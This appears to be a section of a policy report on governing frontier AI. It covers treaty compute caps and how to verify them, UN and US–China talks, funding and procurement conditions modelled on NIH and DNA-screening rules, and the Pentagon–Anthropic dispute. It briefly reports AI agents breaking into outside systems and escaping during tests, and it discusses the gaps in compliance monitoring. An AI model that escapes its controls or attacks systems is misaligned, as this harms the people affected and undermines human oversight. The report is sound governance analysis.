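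At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, the scientists called for compulsory registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies. Developers would give authorities their risk assessments, risk management policies and predictions of how their systems would behave. Outside auditors would check safety and information security.

In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists added red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to make weapons of mass destruction. They also proposed that countries get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met international standards. This is close to the scheme of Trager and colleagues. A third statement, from Venice in September 2024, called for an international body to make sure that states adopted a minimum set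 of precautions, consisting of registration, disclosure and "tripwires" (signs of danger, agreed in advance, that would trigger a response).

Under these proposals, developers would report mostly to their own governments. The statements do not specify what governments would then have to tell each other, so a treaty would need to add this. A state would gain about as much by running a lax register as by deceiving the certifiers.

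### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

All these designs need a way to check how much computing power a country is using. How hard that is depends largely on the threshold. A training run of C operations on n chips, each performing r operations per second, takes C / (n × r) seconds. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

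| Training compute | Chips for a run of 29 days | Electricity | Who uses this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1 | 1.4 kilowatts | Miotti, for safeguards |
| 10²³ | 100 | 140 kilowatts | Bilge, for a joint laboratory |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Miotti and MIRI, for a ban; Trager and colleagues, for regulation |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 14 megawatts | The EU's AI Act and the campaign group PauseAI |
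| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | California, New York and Illinois |

Low compute thresholds give more warning but are much harder to verify. A site that draws 140 megawatts uses as much electricity as a city and is hard to hide from satellites, while one that draws 1.4 megawatts could fit into an ordinary office building. At a threshold of 10²¹ operations, inspectors would be looking for a single chip that uses about as much power as a hair dryer. Newer chips are several times faster, so a cheater would need even fewer.

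Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the easiest source of evidence, followed by remote sensing, inspections and monitoring devices in the chips. Customs records help because few companies make advanced chips. An investigator can compare the chips a country has bought with those in its declared data centres and ask about any that are missing. This works less well for a country that makes its own chips.

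Inspections of declared data centres could leak secrets, as they could at an SL5 site. A developer may want to prove that it is not training a forbidden model without revealing the model it is training. Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads, designing instruments that measure a warhead's radiation behind a barrier and show only a green or red light, so an inspector can confirm the warhead is real without learning its design.

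*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a comparable method for AI. Each chip periodically records a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. Later, the developer submits a record of the whole training run. Inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen steps and check whether the results match the fingerprints. They could do this in a sealed facility, built by both sides, that reports only whether the results match.

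Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a developer used 10% of its chips for a secret project and inspectors examined 30 at random, they would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing all the chips used for the project. If the project used only 1% of the chips, they would have to examine about 300 to be equally confident.

The method can't find undeclared chips. It also needs tamper-resistant chips, so states would have to modify or retire millions already in use. A fingerprint shows how large a training run was, but not whether the model is dangerous. States could therefore verify a cap on training size with much less access than they would need under a treaty that depends on testing the models. Testers would need access to the weights in use, which the strictest proposals for weight security try to deny to any outsider.

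### The Security Council and the US–China talks

France put AI on the UN Security Council's agenda on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting mechanism, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licences for frontier AI.

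Company heads also asked for international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for systems that let states assess frontier models. The head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked two months earlier, spoke at the meeting too.

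The governments disagreed more. France's foreign minister urged states to make rules together within the UN, and Britain's foreign secretary called for transparency from companies, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. China's ambassador asked for cooperation that gave equal weight to development and safety. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative agreed that humans must keep control of AI but wanted each state to decide on its own controls. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes the American position as a rejection of international controls.

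China supported cooperation in general, but a government can favour global governance without accepting foreign inspectors. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council endorsed a compute cap in these reports. Incident reporting came closest to common ground, since both OpenAI and Bengio supported it and it doesn't require anyone to stop training.

The United States and China have also been talking directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always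 take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

A channel for reporting incidents, like the hotline in Miotti's draft, could stop one country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. If American test agents broke into a Chinese power company, a quick message with the agents' network addresses would help China stop them and make retaliation less likely. But neither government has publicly promised to tell the other which models it is training or how they performed in tests.

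### Sovereignty, speed, outsiders and incumbents

Russia objected on grounds of sovereignty, and the United States shares much of that objection. Governments do not want foreigners to inspect companies whose models their armed forces may use. But states have accepted foreign inspections before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, probably because demanding one amounts to a public accusation. Routine inspections would suit an AI treaty better because they do not imply an accusation. Certification is less intrusive, since each country's own officials deal with its companies, but it also offers less proof.

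Treaties are also slow. Two years after the Council of Europe's convention opened for signature, it had one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force. The organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 still does not exist, though they hoped states could agree on its structure within six months of a summit.

States can reduce this problem by putting only the principles in the treaty and letting a technical body change the numerical limits. Members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already controls, and the vote binds every member without new ratifications. Scholefield and colleagues would similarly let the testing institutes set and revise the compute threshold. This makes the treaty faster to update, but legislators may be reluctant to approve a limit that foreign experts can lower later.

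Countries outside a treaty could attract the developers it restricts. A treaty without the United States would not cover most frontier developers, and one without China would give American companies a strong argument against it. Export controls on chips could keep smaller countries from becoming havens, but they would not stop China, which makes its own AI chips, and wider use of them would give other countries more reason to build their own supply. Even a country without the chips to train a model can run one whose weights it has stolen or downloaded, so a treaty on training would also need rules on security and open-weight models.

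A partial agreement can still be useful. Allies that shared incident reports would learn more than each would alone, whether or not China joined. A cap on training, by contrast, requires each member to give up something that outsiders may continue to do. It makes sense for states to start with measures that help them even if others refuse to join, and to leave limits on training until the main rivals can verify compliance.

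The last objection is that the rules would protect the leading companies. OpenAI can pay for auditors and lawyers more easily than a newcomer can, and two of the contributors to the certification proposal worked for Microsoft. A high threshold largely meets this concern, because anyone who can afford 100,000 chips can afford an audit, but a threshold of 10²¹ operations would burden university laboratories. A cap could also protect the leaders from stronger competitors, since MIRI's version would leave today's models in service while preventing anyone from training a better one.

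Poorer countries have a similar complaint, since they would accept limits on a technology that others already have. Trager and colleagues propose giving them seats on the organisation's board, help with monitoring and a share in the technology's benefits. Several other proposals would concentrate the most advanced work in one international laboratory. That would end the race between companies, but whoever controlled the laboratory would have more power than any company has now. Scholefield and colleagues would therefore not exempt such a laboratory from their treaty, so its models would face the same audits as everyone else's.

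## Public funding as a lever: grants, contracts and computing power with conditions

A government can set conditions on its funding even when it lacks the consent of other states for a treaty or a legislative majority for a law. For example, it can pay only developers that protect their model weights or report incidents. An agency can often set these conditions in its grant terms or contracts, but they bind only developers that choose to take the money.

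### When the money is worth the condition

A recipient has reason to accept a condition if the combined value of the money and the standing it brings exceeds the combined burden of compliance and disclosure. The value of the money depends on the recipient's next best offer. Standing matters because the government's trust in a company can lead customers and investors to trust it more. The burden of disclosure includes the risk that secrets reach competitors.

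Suppose a government requires everyone it funds to meet a security standard for model weights and to report serious incidents. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars a year.

| Recipient | Money (M) | Standing (S) | Compliance (C) | Disclosure (D) | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | Yes |
| Start-up | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | Yes, narrowly |
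| Large developer | 60 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | No |

The laboratory depends on grants and already publishes its methods, so disclosure would add almost nothing to its costs. The start-up gets free computing time worth $2 million. If an investor offered the same computing for $1 million, the public offer would save the start-up only $1 million, and the start-up would refuse it. The large developer would not rebuild its data centres for a contract of this size. It might accept if the government asked only for incident reports, which could cost $10 million to prepare. Governments can therefore get information from large developers for much less money than security improvements.

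AI developers sometimes value the standing that comes with government contracts more than the money. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for $1, evidently for reasons other than immediate revenue.

A recipient could also take the money and ignore the condition. In the example, the laboratory would save $300,000 a year by doing so. If getting caught cost it five years of funding and standing, worth $20 million, cheating would save it money on average only if the yearly chance of getting caught were below 1.5%. A long ban can deter cheating even when inspections are infrequent, but only among recipients that need the money.

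### The NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA

The clearest precedent comes from biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, published safety rules for such work. NIH was not a regulator, so it made the rules a condition of its grants. In the following years Congress considered bills to extend the rules to private companies but passed none.

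The current text of the Guidelines (NIH, 2024) requires an institution that takes NIH money for recombinant or synthetic DNA research to follow them in all such research, "irrespective of the source of funding". For example, if a university has one NIH grant for work on modified yeast, another laboratory on the same campus must also follow the Guidelines when it modifies a virus, even if only a drug company funds that work.

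The reason, according to a training document from Nova Southeastern University, is that biosafety means little unless all the investigators at an institution observe it. An escaped microbe is equally dangerous to the neighbours no matter who paid for the experiment. Other funders chose a narrower rule. The National Science Foundation's *Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* applied the same Guidelines only to research funded by the foundation.

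NIH leaves most of the supervision to the institution, which must have a biosafety committee that reviews experiments. Anyone may report a breach. If a privately funded project breaks the rules, NIH can cut its own funding for all recombinant DNA research at the institution, or require NIH approval before any such project goes ahead. Researchers can therefore lose their grants because of another laboratory's breach, which gives the institution a strong reason to monitor privately funded work too.

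The condition is weaker abroad. It covers research that NIH funds and some human trials of materials developed with NIH money, but not a foreign institution's other research. Researchers follow the host country's rules if it has any; otherwise, an NIH-approved review body and a national authority must both accept the project. NIH has thus extended a safety standard to other countries without a treaty, though only for work tied to its funding.

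### How well the condition held

NIH punished people who broke the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without the required approval. NIH withdrew part of his funding, and he lost his position as head of his division. NIH could penalize him for an experiment done abroad because he still depended on American grants.

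Reporting worked less well. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. When NIH then asked researchers about trials using the same type of virus, they reported 691 serious adverse events. They had previously reported only 39 of these to NIH as the Guidelines required. Grant money had persuaded institutions to set up committees and sign assurances, but had not ensured that they told the funder when something went wrong. Some institutions also seem to have misunderstood which projects the Guidelines covered. NIH (2002) reminded institutions that "even privately funded projects" had to comply if the institution received NIH support for such research.

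Companies without NIH money could ignore the Guidelines, which only "encouraged" them to comply, as they still do today. In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, for example, a Harvard team took its experiment to a British military laboratory in 1978 because the Guidelines required very strict containment for human genes. Genentech, a privately funded start-up, was not bound by the Guidelines. It also used synthetic DNA, for which the rules were less strict, and it won the race. Using synthetic DNA probably helped Genentech more than being outside the Guidelines, but the Harvard scientists had no choice about the containment.

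Many companies later followed the Guidelines voluntarily and asked NIH to review their plans. They had reasons other than grants, including concerns about lawsuits, insurance and public opinion. Some were also legally required to comply, because Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines binding on everyone in the city in 1977. Legislators there did not have to write technical rules because NIH, the funder, had already written them.

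An AI version could require any developer that takes federal money for frontier models to meet a security standard in all its frontier work. This would include research prototypes and models that only the company's own staff use, which state and EU rules barely cover. The OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face break-in would have been covered if the company had held one contract with this condition. But the Gelsinger case suggests that fear of losing money would not reliably make recipients report incidents, so the funder would also need to look for unreported ones.

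### Paying only for DNA from approved suppliers

A newer American rule uses researchers' purchases to change how their suppliers behave. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the rule back to voluntary government guidance from 2010, which the government revised in 2023 and then turned into a funding requirement under President Biden's executive order on AI.

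The White House published the resulting framework on 29 April 2024. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding had to buy from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Agencies then had to add this condition to their paperwork. In *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), for example, the Department of Energy gave contracting officers a standard clause, DOE-H-2088. Suppliers only had to attest that they complied. ARI, an American advocacy group, argued in *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that relying on suppliers' own word left dangerous gaps, and recommended audits and mock attacks.

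In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late, and will apply in full from October 2027. During the delay, suppliers had little reason to invest in a system that the government might soon change, which is a weakness of conditions that rest on executive policy.

The new policy is stricter than the old one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main duties:

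- Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, through screening software that NIST has verified.
- They must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, adds that the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. Researchers therefore have to check only one list. A violation can end funding immediately and bar the recipient from federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. False statements may lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

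Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals remain free to buy elsewhere. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may find it simplest to screen every order, but one that serves only private buyers can save the cost of screening and undercut its competitors. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes experts on other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT notes that short sequences escape screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about machines already in use, which the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back but does not cover. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move to verification real progress, but doubts NIST will have enough money for the work.

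Two bills in Congress would extend screening to all suppliers, and major American DNA companies support legislation covering the whole market. Companies that already pay for screening have a commercial reason to want such a law, because it would remove the advantage of competitors that don't. A funding condition can therefore build support for a later law.

For AI, a similar rule could require federally funded researchers to use only models and cloud services from an approved list. Developers would have to meet the security standard to keep these customers, even if they took no grants. The rule would probably influence cloud companies, which sell to many universities, more than a frontier developer that earns nearly all its money from businesses and the public.

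### A duty to report privately funded work

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread or resist vaccines. If someone other than the federal government pays for such experiments, or for work that could have such results, institutions must report it each year to their main federal funder. The funder must protect legitimate trade secrets.

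A scientist whose federally funded project may have unexpectedly crossed the policy's threshold must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report this can lead to a loss of federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. A new review board may randomly audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists declare that their proposals raise no such concern.

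Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that research the government had already suspended stays suspended until the agencies finish their guidance and set up the reviews. There is no record yet of how well institutions report. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping such research everywhere in the United States would take a statute. The policy does not restrict purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, so developing an AI model that designs pathogens would not by itself be banned.

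Its treatment of private research would still be a useful example for AI. A government contract could require a developer to give the agency a confidential yearly list of all its frontier models, including those it never sells. Providing this list would cost far less than rebuilding a data centre, and the agency would at least know which models to ask about.

### Security clauses in government contracts

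Contracts let governments set conditions for companies that do not want grants. A US agency generally needs an authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) before it can put its data in a company's cloud. FedRAMP uses controls from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue the SL5 Standard also builds on. The usual baseline for sensitive but unclassified systems has 323 controls. An outside assessor normally tests them, and other agencies can reuse the result.

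The Defense Department has a separate scheme for its contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The lowest of its three levels has 15 basic requirements and lets companies assess themselves. The second level covers sensitive defence information and has 110 requirements. The department began adding CMMC to contracts on 10 November 2025 and plans to make outside assessments common at the second level a year later.

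Breaking such clauses can be expensive. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle claims that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in defence and space contracts. A former university official had brought the case under the False Claims Act and received a share of the settlement. Employees of frontier developers would have a similar reason to report it if their company falsely certified its security to the government.

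Both schemes protect government information and cover only the systems that handle it. A developer could hold its public-sector chatbot to the highest standard while training its next model on a poorly secured network. FedRAMP would not have covered OpenAI's hacking test, which used no government data. A developer can also sell its model through Amazon's or Microsoft's authorised cloud, in which case the cloud company does much of the compliance work.

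Congress has started to address this in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover threats such as theft and tampering and be built into existing schemes such as CMMC. It could cite SL3 or a European standard such as EN 304 223 for technical detail, but the department would have to apply it to the developer's training systems to protect the weights where they are produced.

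A White House memorandum of December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures for buying language models. Agencies must obtain documents such as a model card, which describes a model's uses and limits, and give users a way to report bad outputs. The memorandum's main purpose is to keep what the administration regards as ideological bias out of the models, but the document requirements would be just as useful to a buyer concerned about hacking or loss of control.

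### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A powerful customer can also demand fewer safeguards. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the use of Claude, Anthropic's model, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would have removed both limits.

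The talks failed within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the chronology from the court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

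Few people would have questioned the Pentagon's right to buy another company's model instead, but its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the designation was based on a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, which lets an excluded company go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Hegseth made a second designation under another law, and Anthropic challenged that one in San Francisco.

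The two courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. As Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports, she pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it.

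On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The majority rejected the retaliation claim. Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights.

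The military has a reasonable interest in tools that a supplier cannot switch off during an operation, but it is less clear why protecting that interest required more than ending the contract. The courts applied different laws, so the outcomes can coexist, but their findings on retaliation are hard to reconcile. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

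Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, far more than the contract was worth. Part of the damage may come from contractors' caution. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers from Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which is more than the order still in effect requires. Anthropic still kept its two limits. It went public in November in the largest share offering on record, according to the Associated Press, so losing the Pentagon as a customer did not cut it off from private money.

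If the ruling stands, a future defence secretary could use the same law for the opposite purpose and exclude a developer that refused to protect its weights. But developers would have more reason to fear that any safeguard they wrote into a contract could be used against them. Governments that want companies to keep such safeguards would do better to specify in advance which ones a supplier may insist on.

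### Conditions on public computing power

Conditions are easier to enforce on the use of publicly owned computers than on grants, because the operator controls the machines. An agency that gives a company money for chips has to trust the company or inspect it afterwards. The operator of a public data centre can log how much computing power each project uses, limit how fast data leaves the building and stop a training run that breaks the rules. It can also build the security measures once for all users, which lowers each user's compliance costs.

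Governments already give researchers and small companies time on public computers through programs such as the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, Britain's AI Research Resource and the EU's AI Factories. These programs' conditions mostly concern who may apply and for what purpose. This was reasonable while the projects they supported were far below the frontier, but the computers are getting larger.

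The EU now plans seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The European Commission's original plan called for around 100,000 advanced chips in each. With that many chips, a developer could pass the American states' compute threshold in a month or less.

Developers that use a gigafactory and sell their models in the EU will have to follow the AI Act regardless of their access contract, but the contract could add duties that the Act leaves out. It could require a developer to report an agent that escaped during a test, even if the Act's exemption for research applied. It could also require a security level, such as SL3, to be in place before anyone trains a model above a given size there.

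Private investors are due to pay for part of the gigafactories, and they may resist rules that deter paying customers. If the conditions applied only to the publicly funded share of the computing time, a developer could avoid them by buying time from the other share. The EU could follow NIH's example and apply the conditions to the whole site. Strict terms might still send some start-ups to commercial clouds, but a start-up that cannot afford its own security team might welcome a well-guarded site.

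### Withholding money from states with AI laws

The Trump administration has also used funding conditions against state AI regulation. According to CSIS, its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit the money if the state's rules might make it less effective. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42 billion broadband programme, as far as federal law allows. It also told agencies to look for other grants that could carry such a condition.

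The threat did not stop New York or Illinois from adopting laws that require safety disclosure. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and Illinois adopted its law seven months later. The sums may be too small to influence a state's decision. California's whole broadband allocation is about $1.9 billion, paid over several years, while the state's budget is more than $300 billion a year.

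The Supreme Court has limited the conditions that Congress can attach to federal money for states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol, but said that such conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the funds and not coerce states. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it found that Congress had coerced states by threatening to withhold all their existing Medicaid funding, which made up more than 10% of the average state's budget.

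The threat to broadband funding is much closer in size to the one in the highway case, so a court would probably not call it compulsion, but it is easier to challenge on other grounds. Congress passed the broadband programme in 2021 without mentioning AI laws, and the word "onerous" gives a state little idea of what it may enact. The condition is also only weakly related to laying cable, although the administration argues that conflicting AI rules could hold back the services for which people need fast internet. Finally, the president cannot add conditions that Congress has not authorised. A federal appeals court ruled against him on that ground in 2018, after he tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers.

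Similar limits protect companies and universities. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold funds from an entire university if one of its schools kept military recruiters out, which supports conditions as broad as NIH's. But in a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS, it held that the government could not make recipients adopt its opinions as their own. Requiring recipients to guard model weights or report break-ins should therefore be lawful, but requiring them to declare that AI is or is not dangerous probably would not be.

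States can set their own funding conditions even if Congress overrides their AI laws. The December order's proposal for such an override excluded state procurement. But a state must act as a buyer and not use its purchases to regulate. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was punishing conduct that federal law already governed. A contract clause on the security of the model a state agency uses would be easier to defend than a boycott of any developer with a poor record.

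### Public money against private spending

NIH could impose its Guidelines on universities because it spends nearly $50 billion a year and few American medical schools could operate without its money. No government has comparable financial leverage over frontier AI developers. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports what the largest spenders plan to spend this year: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These plans total up to $740 billion.

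| Public sum | Time in which the four companies spend as much |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Pentagon contract, $200 million | Less than 3 hours |
| The EU's seven gigafactories, about €30 billion | Less than 3 weeks |
| NIH's yearly budget, nearly $50 billion | Less than 4 weeks |

The comparison is rough, since capital spending covers more than AI and the gigafactories will take years to build. But the gap is so large that conditions on research grants cannot make the biggest developers do anything expensive. Such conditions could still bind most university laboratories and some start-ups, which matters because a dangerous biology model can need far less computing power than a frontier chatbot.

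Purchasing gives governments more influence. US federal agencies spend over $100 billion a year on information technology, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for that money. They would find it much harder to refuse a requirement in every federal cloud contract than one in a single AI contract. If the requirement covered their internal models, as the NIH Guidelines cover privately funded experiments, it could reach developers that have refused to sign voluntary codes. But a government can do more damage with an arbitrary demand when more money is at stake, so the conditions need to be public and open to challenge in court.

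Governments could also set the same condition together. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign DNA suppliers to adopt American screening requirements without a treaty, to keep their access to the American market. She recommends aligning the rules with ISO standards, which would let a supplier meet several countries' conditions with one system. Allies could do this for AI by putting the same clause on security and incident reports into all their contracts. Each could start when it next renews a contract, but they would first have to agree on the wording and on whose audits to accept.
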